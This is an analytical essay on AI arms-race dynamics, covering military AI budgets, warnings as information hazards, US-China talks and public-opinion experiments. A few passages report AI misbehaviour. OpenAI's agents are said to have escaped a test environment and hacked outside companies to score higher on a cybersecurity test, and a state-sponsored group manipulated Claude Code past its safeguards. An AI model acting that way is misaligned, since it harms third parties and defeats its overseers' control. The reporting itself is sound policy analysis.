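National budgets are harder to compare because governments count different things as AI. The Pentagon first listed autonomy as a separate category in its 2026 budget request, and asked for $13.4 billion. That fits Scharre's estimate that AI makes up about 1% of American defence spending. For 2027 the administration requested more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare, although a request is not approved spending.

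China publishes no comparable total. In 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University used public procurement records to estimate that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and public records leave out secret contracts, so current spending could be many times higher.

| Spending or revenue | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement | Two years from July 2025 | $0.2 billion |
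| PLA spending on AI (2021 estimate) | One year | More than $1.6 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs | January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomy | 2026 financial year | $13.4 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2025 | More than $400 billion |

One laboratory earned more in three months than the Pentagon requested for autonomy in a year, and four technology companies' capital spending was about thirty times that request. Much of a drone budget also goes on airframes, motors and boats, while most of the four companies' recent investment has gone into data centres, which general AI needs. The 2027 request would narrow the spending gap if Congress approved it, but the military money would still buy different things.

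Anthropic's growth is some evidence that a laboratory can do without military contracts. Its revenue rose by about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after the ban. Growth was slower than before, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to competition and weaker models. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul.

### What a contract's value leaves out

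The Pentagon had far more influence over Anthropic than $200 million would suggest, because its contractors are also Anthropic customers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also warned in its share prospectus that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

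Governments also decide which chips companies may export and can approve or delay power stations, so laboratories cannot secure chips and electricity with money alone. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists Anthropic's dependence on chips from Taiwan and threats to its access to electricity among the main risks in the prospectus. Chinese laboratories also depend on the state, which can steer scarce chips towards favoured companies.

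Anthropic spent an average of about $1.5 billion a month on computing in early 2026. If a government considered a laboratory spending at that rate vital to defence, and removed obstacles so that a month's worth of computing power arrived a month early, that computing would be worth more than seven times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. No military AI budget would include it.

The Pentagon's AI chief gave the laboratories political protection when he argued against a slowdown, but the effect of such protection is just as hard to estimate. Nobody has measured how often arguments like his block a rule that would have delayed a training run, and a government that wanted economic growth might have rejected the same rule anyway.

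The Anthropic case shows that the same power can be used against a laboratory. Officials praised Claude and then tried to cut Anthropic off from much of the economy. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was instead a step towards the government control that Tomasik predicted in 2013, and Nolan counts possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus. So far, however, the American government has tried to dictate how it may use a private model but has not taken over building one.

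### A military asset that nobody built as a weapon

Commercial and military AI are hardest to separate in cyber operations. Suppose a program on a server fails to check the length of incoming messages. An attacker can send one that is too long, so that it spills into another part of the computer's memory and runs the attacker's commands. A model that can find the missing check can write a repair, but finding it also shows where to attack. Companies that sell programming assistants train their models to be good at finding such flaws, which is the first step for both defenders and attackers.

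Modern AI assistants can read code, run it, see why it failed, change it and try again, which saves a software company hours of work. An intruder works in much the same way, testing one entry point after another, so a laboratory that improves an assistant's coding may also improve its hacking by accident. This is unlikely to happen with drone guidance, which has no such overlap with office work.

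Criminals and spies can benefit from the commercial versions of these models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it described as sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude Code, its commercial programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded, according to the prospectus. The group had to manipulate the tool to get around its safeguards, but it didn't have to build a model, win a contract or pass a security check. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has some interest in showing that its products are powerful as well as in admitting the danger.

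In May 2026, Michael called Anthropic's later model Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software, according to Freedom Bunker. Agencies across the government were dealing with Mythos, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk two months earlier. In August, Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas.

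The definitions of autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva concern the choice of targets for force, so they do not cover a model that finds software flaws. Rival governments may still react to one. If a laboratory in one country releases a model that finds flaws much faster than people can, every other country has to consider whether its power grid and army networks are safe. One response is to obtain an equally capable model for defence. Other governments cannot tell whether that country will use the model only to fix flaws, so the security dilemma extends to frontier models.

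## What warnings about an arms race do to governments and developers

Most ministers cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they learn what a rival's models can do from advisers, company executives, scientists and the press. How these sources describe the competition can change how strongly a government reacts to it.

Someone who talks about an AI arms race may be telling a government that it is behind and must win, that the race endangers everyone in it, or only that the technology will be extremely powerful. Speakers often mix these messages, but each can prompt a different response from officials and company founders.

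| Message | What an official may do | What a founder may do |
|---|---|---|
| We are behind and must win | Raise budgets, loosen rules, restrict exports to the rival | Ask for contracts and for freedom from regulation |
| A race is under way and endangers everyone | Open talks, or prepare in case talks fail | Call for common limits, or start a more careful company |
| This technology is extremely powerful | Fund it, regulate it, or both | Try to build it before someone less trustworthy does |

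The moratorium model from Roussel and colleagues helps explain how a warning about danger could speed up a race. In their example of two evenly matched states, with σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk from racing, a joint pause can hold only if (1 + C)/W is at least about 2.6, where C is the harm from a catastrophe and W is the winner's advantage. If both states start with C at 1 and W at 0.7, the ratio is 2.9 and each would pause if the other did. Now a scientist convinces them that AI is more powerful than they thought, which raises C to 1.4 and W to 1. Both states fear a catastrophe more, but the ratio has fallen to 2.4, so they race. A warning restrains them only if it raises their fear of catastrophe enough to outweigh any increase in their desire to win.

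### The case against publicity

In a 2010 footnote that Tomasik quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever more capable AI. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created AI first. Chalmers thought an arms race might begin once people understood the potential consequences. American officials would see risks in their own AI but far greater ones in China's, so explaining the danger to them could lead them to speed up development.

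This anecdote is about one group of soldiers who were considering whether the United States would stop alone. Someone can reject stopping alone and still accept a limit that binds both sides.

Bostrom generalised this worry in his 2011 paper on information hazards. Some true information is dangerous because it contains instructions, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Other information contains no instructions but draws attention to a possibility that was already public, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. A defence ministry could worry about thousands of published technologies, and it learns from a prominent warning which one to take seriously. Most warnings about an AI race are attention hazards.

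Deciding whether to publish is harder when many people could do it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing an argument would do one unit of harm on balance. Each person who knows the argument misjudges its value by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one unit, and publishes if the result looks positive. One person has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. If five people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

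1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

With ten people it is about 82%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, because nobody else can take the information back.

The three philosophers recommended that people in this position defer to the group. If the five published only when a majority favoured it, the chance of a mistake would fall to 3%. Tomasik made a modest attempt at this by talking privately with others before he posted his essay. Deferring works less well when people make the same mistake, as they may if they have all read the same books, and it does not restrain a company that profits from spreading the message.

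### Tomasik's reasons for speaking openly

Tomasik thought nobody could contain the basic idea of superpowerful AI, because films had already made it familiar. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, after the Chinese government published its national AI plan. Silence among essayists would indeed have hidden little, because they had no control over that plan's release. Still, people can know an idea from films without believing it, and an attention hazard arises precisely when the facts are already public.

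He also argued that governments could not design inspections or restrictions without knowing what technology they were dealing with. This is hard to dispute, and officials have started to learn about it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But testing its own models does not show a country what its rival is building.

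Tomasik's argument about timing has held up less well. He expected governments to cooperate more readily if they considered the problem decades in advance, when they still had time to recover from failed negotiations. Most AI research was public at the time, so a country would have lost little by delaying. Governments let most of that period pass without serious negotiation. By July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories had written, in a letter that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Governments used the time badly, but that is no reason to think the warnings should have come later.

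Another of his reasons was that he had never heard anyone except his friend criticise public discussion of arms races. He recognised that this was weak evidence, since people who thought such discussion dangerous might keep quiet. Critics have since become common, but most object to telling governments that they must win, and few object to warning them that racing is dangerous.

Tomasik expected concrete arms-race scenarios to be a better argument for global governance than vague appeals to harmony, but lobbyists have often used the same scenarios to argue against regulation. His fallback was to encourage international cooperation for other reasons, without mentioning AI races.

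### Missiles, germs and the founding of OpenAI

The best-known American warning about being behind in an arms race was wrong. In 1958 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy and others attacked President Eisenhower over this "missile gap", and Kennedy won the presidency in 1960. A National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961, which drew on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

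Kennedy's government still enlarged the American arsenal, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman missiles alongside the Polaris submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech in San Francisco that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal with more accurate information about Soviet plans. He also described the later Soviet build-up as partly a reaction to the American one.

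The scare probably made the build-up larger, but it did not start it, and much of it would have happened anyway. Eisenhower had approved both Minuteman and Polaris before Kennedy took office, and the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 had shown the world what Soviet rockets could do. McNamara had told reporters as early as February 1961 that there was no gap, so Kennedy's officials did not expand the arsenal simply because they believed in one. McNamara said they did not know what the Soviet Union would build, so they planned for what it was able to build.

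Bostrom's concept of an information hazard covers harm from true information, so it does not fit the missile gap well. More openness might have helped. Eisenhower had photographs from secret spy flights that gave him reason to doubt the alarm, but he would not publish them.

A memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. Writing to a colleague in April 1999, Zawahiri said of biological and chemical weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. American officials had been doing so. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate a city.

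The memo is unusually direct evidence because the person who heard the warning described its effect on him. It does not show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored such weapons. A Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Osama bin Laden had reportedly tried to buy uranium before that. Al-Qaeda started a small programme but is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon. The warnings may have brought the attempt forward by a few years.

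The message interested Zawahiri because it described the weapons as cheap and simple. Warnings about frontier AI describe a powerful technology that costs billions of dollars, so they are more likely to influence rich companies and large states than small groups.

One such company, OpenAI, came out of an email exchange that Elon Musk's lawsuit against it later made public. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google build it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

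This is the West Point argument with Google in place of China. Both men had also absorbed public warnings about AI. Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Altman did the same in an early 2015 blog post that called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The emails show a founder going from fearing a technology to deciding to build it, but they cannot show whether the book changed either man's plans.

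Companies would still have developed powerful AI without OpenAI. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI bet on much larger language models before most of its rivals did, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google and others to hurry. Its founding probably brought general AI closer, though nobody can say by how much. The pattern later repeated when researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, according to the publication Transformer.

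### Selling a race

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

In 2018, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an early critique of talk about an AI race. They argued that such talk can do harm even if no race exists, because it presents other countries as opponents and makes it harder to discuss safety or shared benefits with them. It could also start a real race, in which developers would neglect safety and conflict would become more likely. Winning could also be dangerous, because it could concentrate power in one group. They suggested that researchers and governments describe AI as a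 shared project instead.

Since then, companies have used talk of a race for many purposes. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its 2025 comments on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

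Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is probably an exaggeration, since the same warning of a race with China has supported opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting chip exports, to keep China from reaching AGI first. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that America would win by selling its technology to as much of the world as possible, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on China's own. Other interests and beliefs must therefore also have shaped these policies.

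Over the same period, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for more and won contracts. The timing could mean that lobbying worked or that officials already wanted the technology. Transformer has its own connections to the debate. It discloses that its main funder also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's export controls, and the article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor.

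In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) says companies and politicians use warnings about an arms race to argue that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, a belief Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law.

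Rather than dispute that a race exists, Abiri asks whether deregulation would make a country safer in one. He rejects three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
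- A faster country is a safer one. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more likely, whoever is ahead.

The evidence on catching up supports both sides. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety for it. But a country that slows down alone could lose its lead within months, which is what the companies fear. Much of the research Abiri cites on rules and innovation concerns environmental regulation, where standards pushed carmakers towards products that people wanted to buy. A rule that delayed a training run might not have a similar benefit. His argument is most persuasive about shared dangers, because a rival's mistake can hurt even a country that won the race.

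### The case for naming the rival

People who say the United States is competing with China may be right. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and that the free world's survival was at stake. Amodei warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies advance quickly together, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for cooperation.

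On this view, keeping quiet about China would leave democratic governments unprepared without making China any less capable. A government that acknowledged the rivalry could protect its laboratories from theft and restrict chip exports. If these measures gave it a larger lead, it could be more careful, as in the model from 2013. It might also negotiate more effectively, since governments can hardly agree to limit a competition they deny is happening.

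*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) objects to a narrower claim, that China and the United States are racing for a form of AI that would give the winner lasting dominance. Transformer reports evidence against this claim. China's main plan for applying AI across its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. A serious state programme would also need to pool the country's computing power, which the Chinese government has not done.

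Little public evidence supports the claim that China's government is sprinting towards AGI, although China and the United States do compete over AI. The absence of such a programme from official documents is weak evidence against the claim, because a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The lack of a central computing effort is better evidence, because such an effort would be harder to hide. In support of the claim, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI, although Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

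Some of the people who warn about a rival also profit from doing so. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mostly in energy, chips and data centres. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false.

Exaggeration may do harm in China as well. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In Richardson's terms, American talk of a race may raise China's reaction coefficient by weakening the people who want to keep it low.

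### Warnings that asked for restraint

The nuclear freeze movement is the closest historical example of a mass warning that an arms race endangered both sides. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. A simultaneous, verified halt answered the fear that restraint would let a rival win. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983. The Senate rejected it, and President Reagan said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage.

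The superpowers never adopted the freeze, but Reagan began talks on reducing strategic weapons in 1982, Congress cut back the planned MX missile, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The movement made it politically risky to appear indifferent to nuclear war, so it probably had some influence. But Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons to cut them. Supporters of Reagan's build-up credit the build-up instead. The movement did not visibly worsen the race.

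Calls for restraint in AI have increasingly come from people building the technology. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* soon after its publication on 28 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

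Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as one for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute went much further, seeking a moratorium on superintelligence. It gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

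The employees turned to a government because a laboratory that slowed down alone would risk losing to the others. The danger had also become more concrete a week before the statement, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, long a supporter of rapid development, then said that the industry might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself.

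OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement, as thezvi notes. Endorsing it required little of them, since it committed neither company to delay anything. They might also benefit from international rules that made it harder for newer competitors to catch up.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. At about the same time, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote, and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China.

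Amodei has asked for both a stronger position against China and a slower pace of AI development. These goals can be compatible if a lead gives the United States time to be cautious. But a Chinese official may see US chip restrictions long before any sign of American restraint, and conclude that the United States intends to slow down only after it has won.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American officials were considering AI talks with China before the employees' statement and Amodei's essay. According to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported in spring 2026 that the two governments were weighing official discussions led by Bessent. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had already agreed that people rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

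The new talks grew partly out of trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes exchanges on AI during economic consultations that September. This makes Tomasik's fallback of promoting cooperation on other grounds look more practical, though the negotiators in these talks discussed AI directly.

Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later. They agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it would not make either country build AI more slowly. If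 an American company's escaped AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, for instance, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before Beijing retaliated.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. In a speech the same day, Trump said superintelligence had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else to control or stifle it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

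The United States and China kept competing throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

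This sequence does not show that public warnings caused the talks. The talks were first reported before the July statement, and the July hacking incident gave both governments a reason to seek a way to warn each other. Trade negotiators were also already meeting. The appeals may have made it easier for officials to justify a dialogue, but neither government adopted their central request, to prepare for slowing AI down. There is no sign that the appeals led either government to speed up, since Trump was already committed to winning.

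The most specific result concerns weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human. The first version would stop a drone from choosing its own target, but the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

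## What polls, experiments and the killer-robots campaign show

Cases like the missile gap cannot show what governments would have done without the warning. Experiments can come closer to showing what difference a warning makes. Researchers randomly divide people into similar groups, give each group a different message and compare their answers. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the messages.

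### A test of three messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment of this kind on 2,000 American adults. The polling firm YouGov ran it in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, so it is a historical baseline rather than a guide to current opinion.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages:

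- **Nationalist (505 people).** Some military and industry leaders wanted the United States to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked government memo compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk (493 people).** The two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not fully understand or could not control, and a conflict involving cyber and nuclear weapons might escalate automatically. Elon Musk called competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
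- **Common humanity (492 people).** The warning was the same, but a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking replaced Musk's. Hawking thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could use it for the good of the world.

People then rated two statements on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

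| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on views about military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same study, reports a 27% fall in agreement. The share who agreed was three percentage points lower than in the control group and the share who disagreed six points higher, so the 27% is not the share of people who changed their minds. It is probably a relative fall in the average score. Excluding people who answered "I don't know", the published percentages give an average of about 0.62 in the control group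 and 0.43 in the war-risk group, a fall of roughly 30%.

Even this modest effect may be due to chance. A rough calculation from the same percentages suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about once in sixty comparisons. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three messages on two statements, so the probability of at least one such gap by chance is nearly one in ten. The common-humanity group also read the same warning, word for word, and its support for investment was no lower than the control group's. Musk's mention of a world war may have lowered support, or the real effect may have been small.

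The experiment provides no evidence that warning the public about a race backfires, since neither version of the warning raised support for military AI. The nationalist message did not raise it either, which is a poor result for an argument that companies have often used in Washington. But all four groups, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show the effect of that claim by itself. The claim may already have changed everyone's views before they read the messages.

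Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who warns of an arms race between the United States and China has to explain the policy trade-offs, because most people did not see talks with China and a stronger army as alternatives. The correlation between support for the two was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that support for one always comes with equal opposition to the other. In the war-risk group it was −0.12, which is still weak. Someone who learns that a race could end in nuclear war may want both.

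The chapter suggests telling people that investment in military AI will make cooperation less likely. This might work, but none of the groups read such an explanation. The claim is also disputed, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argued that a strong position would make negotiation easier.

### When people accept autonomous weapons

Surveys on autonomous weapons began as part of a legal argument. The Martens Clause in the laws of war appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, argued that public revulsion at killer robots therefore counted against them in law.

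Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested the claim about revulsion with a survey of 1,000 Americans. About 55% opposed autonomous weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed.

Her question did not mention what other countries were doing or what the weapons might achieve. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, added that context in two survey experiments. When Americans read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons, they became significantly more willing for the United States to develop them. They also became much more willing to use such weapons when this would protect American troops. Horowitz later said in a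 talk that moral qualms go away once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to a student newspaper's account (The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

This is the security dilemma at the level of individual opinion. It also creates a risk for campaigners, because they cannot easily warn of an arms race in autonomous weapons without saying that other countries are building them, which is close to what Horowitz told people to make them more supportive of the weapons.

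Carpenter objected to Horowitz's method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), where he called her survey path-breaking and the starting point for his own. Questions without context are better at showing moral reactions, while scenarios are better at predicting what people would accept in a crisis, but only if the scenarios' assumptions are true. Telling respondents that a weapon will protect soldiers assumes an answer to one of the main points that supporters and opponents dispute.

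The phrase "killer robots" could also distort the answers by making people think of films. In a survey experiment published in 2018, Carpenter and Kevin Young asked Americans which films about armed AI they had seen, and reminded some of them of popular culture before asking about autonomous weapons. People who had watched more of the frightening films were more opposed, especially after a reminder. Only the reminders were randomly assigned, so people who already distrusted machines may simply have chosen to watch those films. Tomasik was probably right that films had made the idea of dangerous AI familiar, and in this case familiarity was associated with opposition to the weapons.

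### Fear of AI and support for military AI

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about their attitudes to military AI more broadly (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Their survey follows the earlier ones but does not repeat Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, because everyone answered the same questions and nobody read a warning first.

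People rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, which ranged from software that recommends safe evacuation routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Jungherr and his co-authors suspect that a system described as offensive would have met more opposition.

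People who worried more about AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk went with about 0.1 points more support across the six uses. The relationship was positive even for the autonomous system that kills. Belief in AI's benefits was a much stronger predictor, with each extra point going with 0.45 points more support.

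Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may conclude that their own country needs it because rivals will have it, as the West Point cadets did. Or they may just think AI is important, and so rate both its dangers and its uses highly. If the first explanation is right, a campaign that made people more afraid of AI could increase support for military AI. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or whether making people more afraid would change their views.

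People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were more likely to oppose the autonomous lethal system, but they were no less supportive of the six uses taken together. Public opposition to killer robots would therefore do little to restrain decision-support software.

### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, although the size of the majority depends on how pollsters count. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people that spring to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent chose 6 or higher, and RAND called this a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public considers AI a race the country must win.

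For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults that June. Only 43% said American leadership was extremely or very important, but another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. The two surveys may have found much the same opinion, since a person who answered 6 out of 10 counts towards RAND's majority but might have told Pew that leadership was only "somewhat" important.

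Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Politicians who say that America is falling behind therefore have a receptive audience, even though Trump and Bessent describe the United States as the leader.

Yet most voters also want rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. When asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean giving up the lead to China. The firm's earlier survey, in March 2025, found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

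These answers are compatible. If 77% of a population think leadership is at least somewhat important and just over half want stricter rules, at least 27% must hold both views. Some of them may want their country to lead but care more about safety. Others may not believe that rules would make the country lose its lead, or may take leadership to mean making the safest systems. Asking about each goal separately measures how many people care about it, but finding out which they care about more requires a question that makes them choose.

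The wording of that choice matters too. In a 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question said the careful approach would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, a goal few people would oppose. If the question had said the fast approach would keep such tools out of China's hands, it might have produced a very different result.

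The AI Policy Institute, which paid for that poll, campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing which question to ask and which answers to publicise. The poll is still evidence, but it deserves less weight than a similar result from a pollster with no position on the issue.

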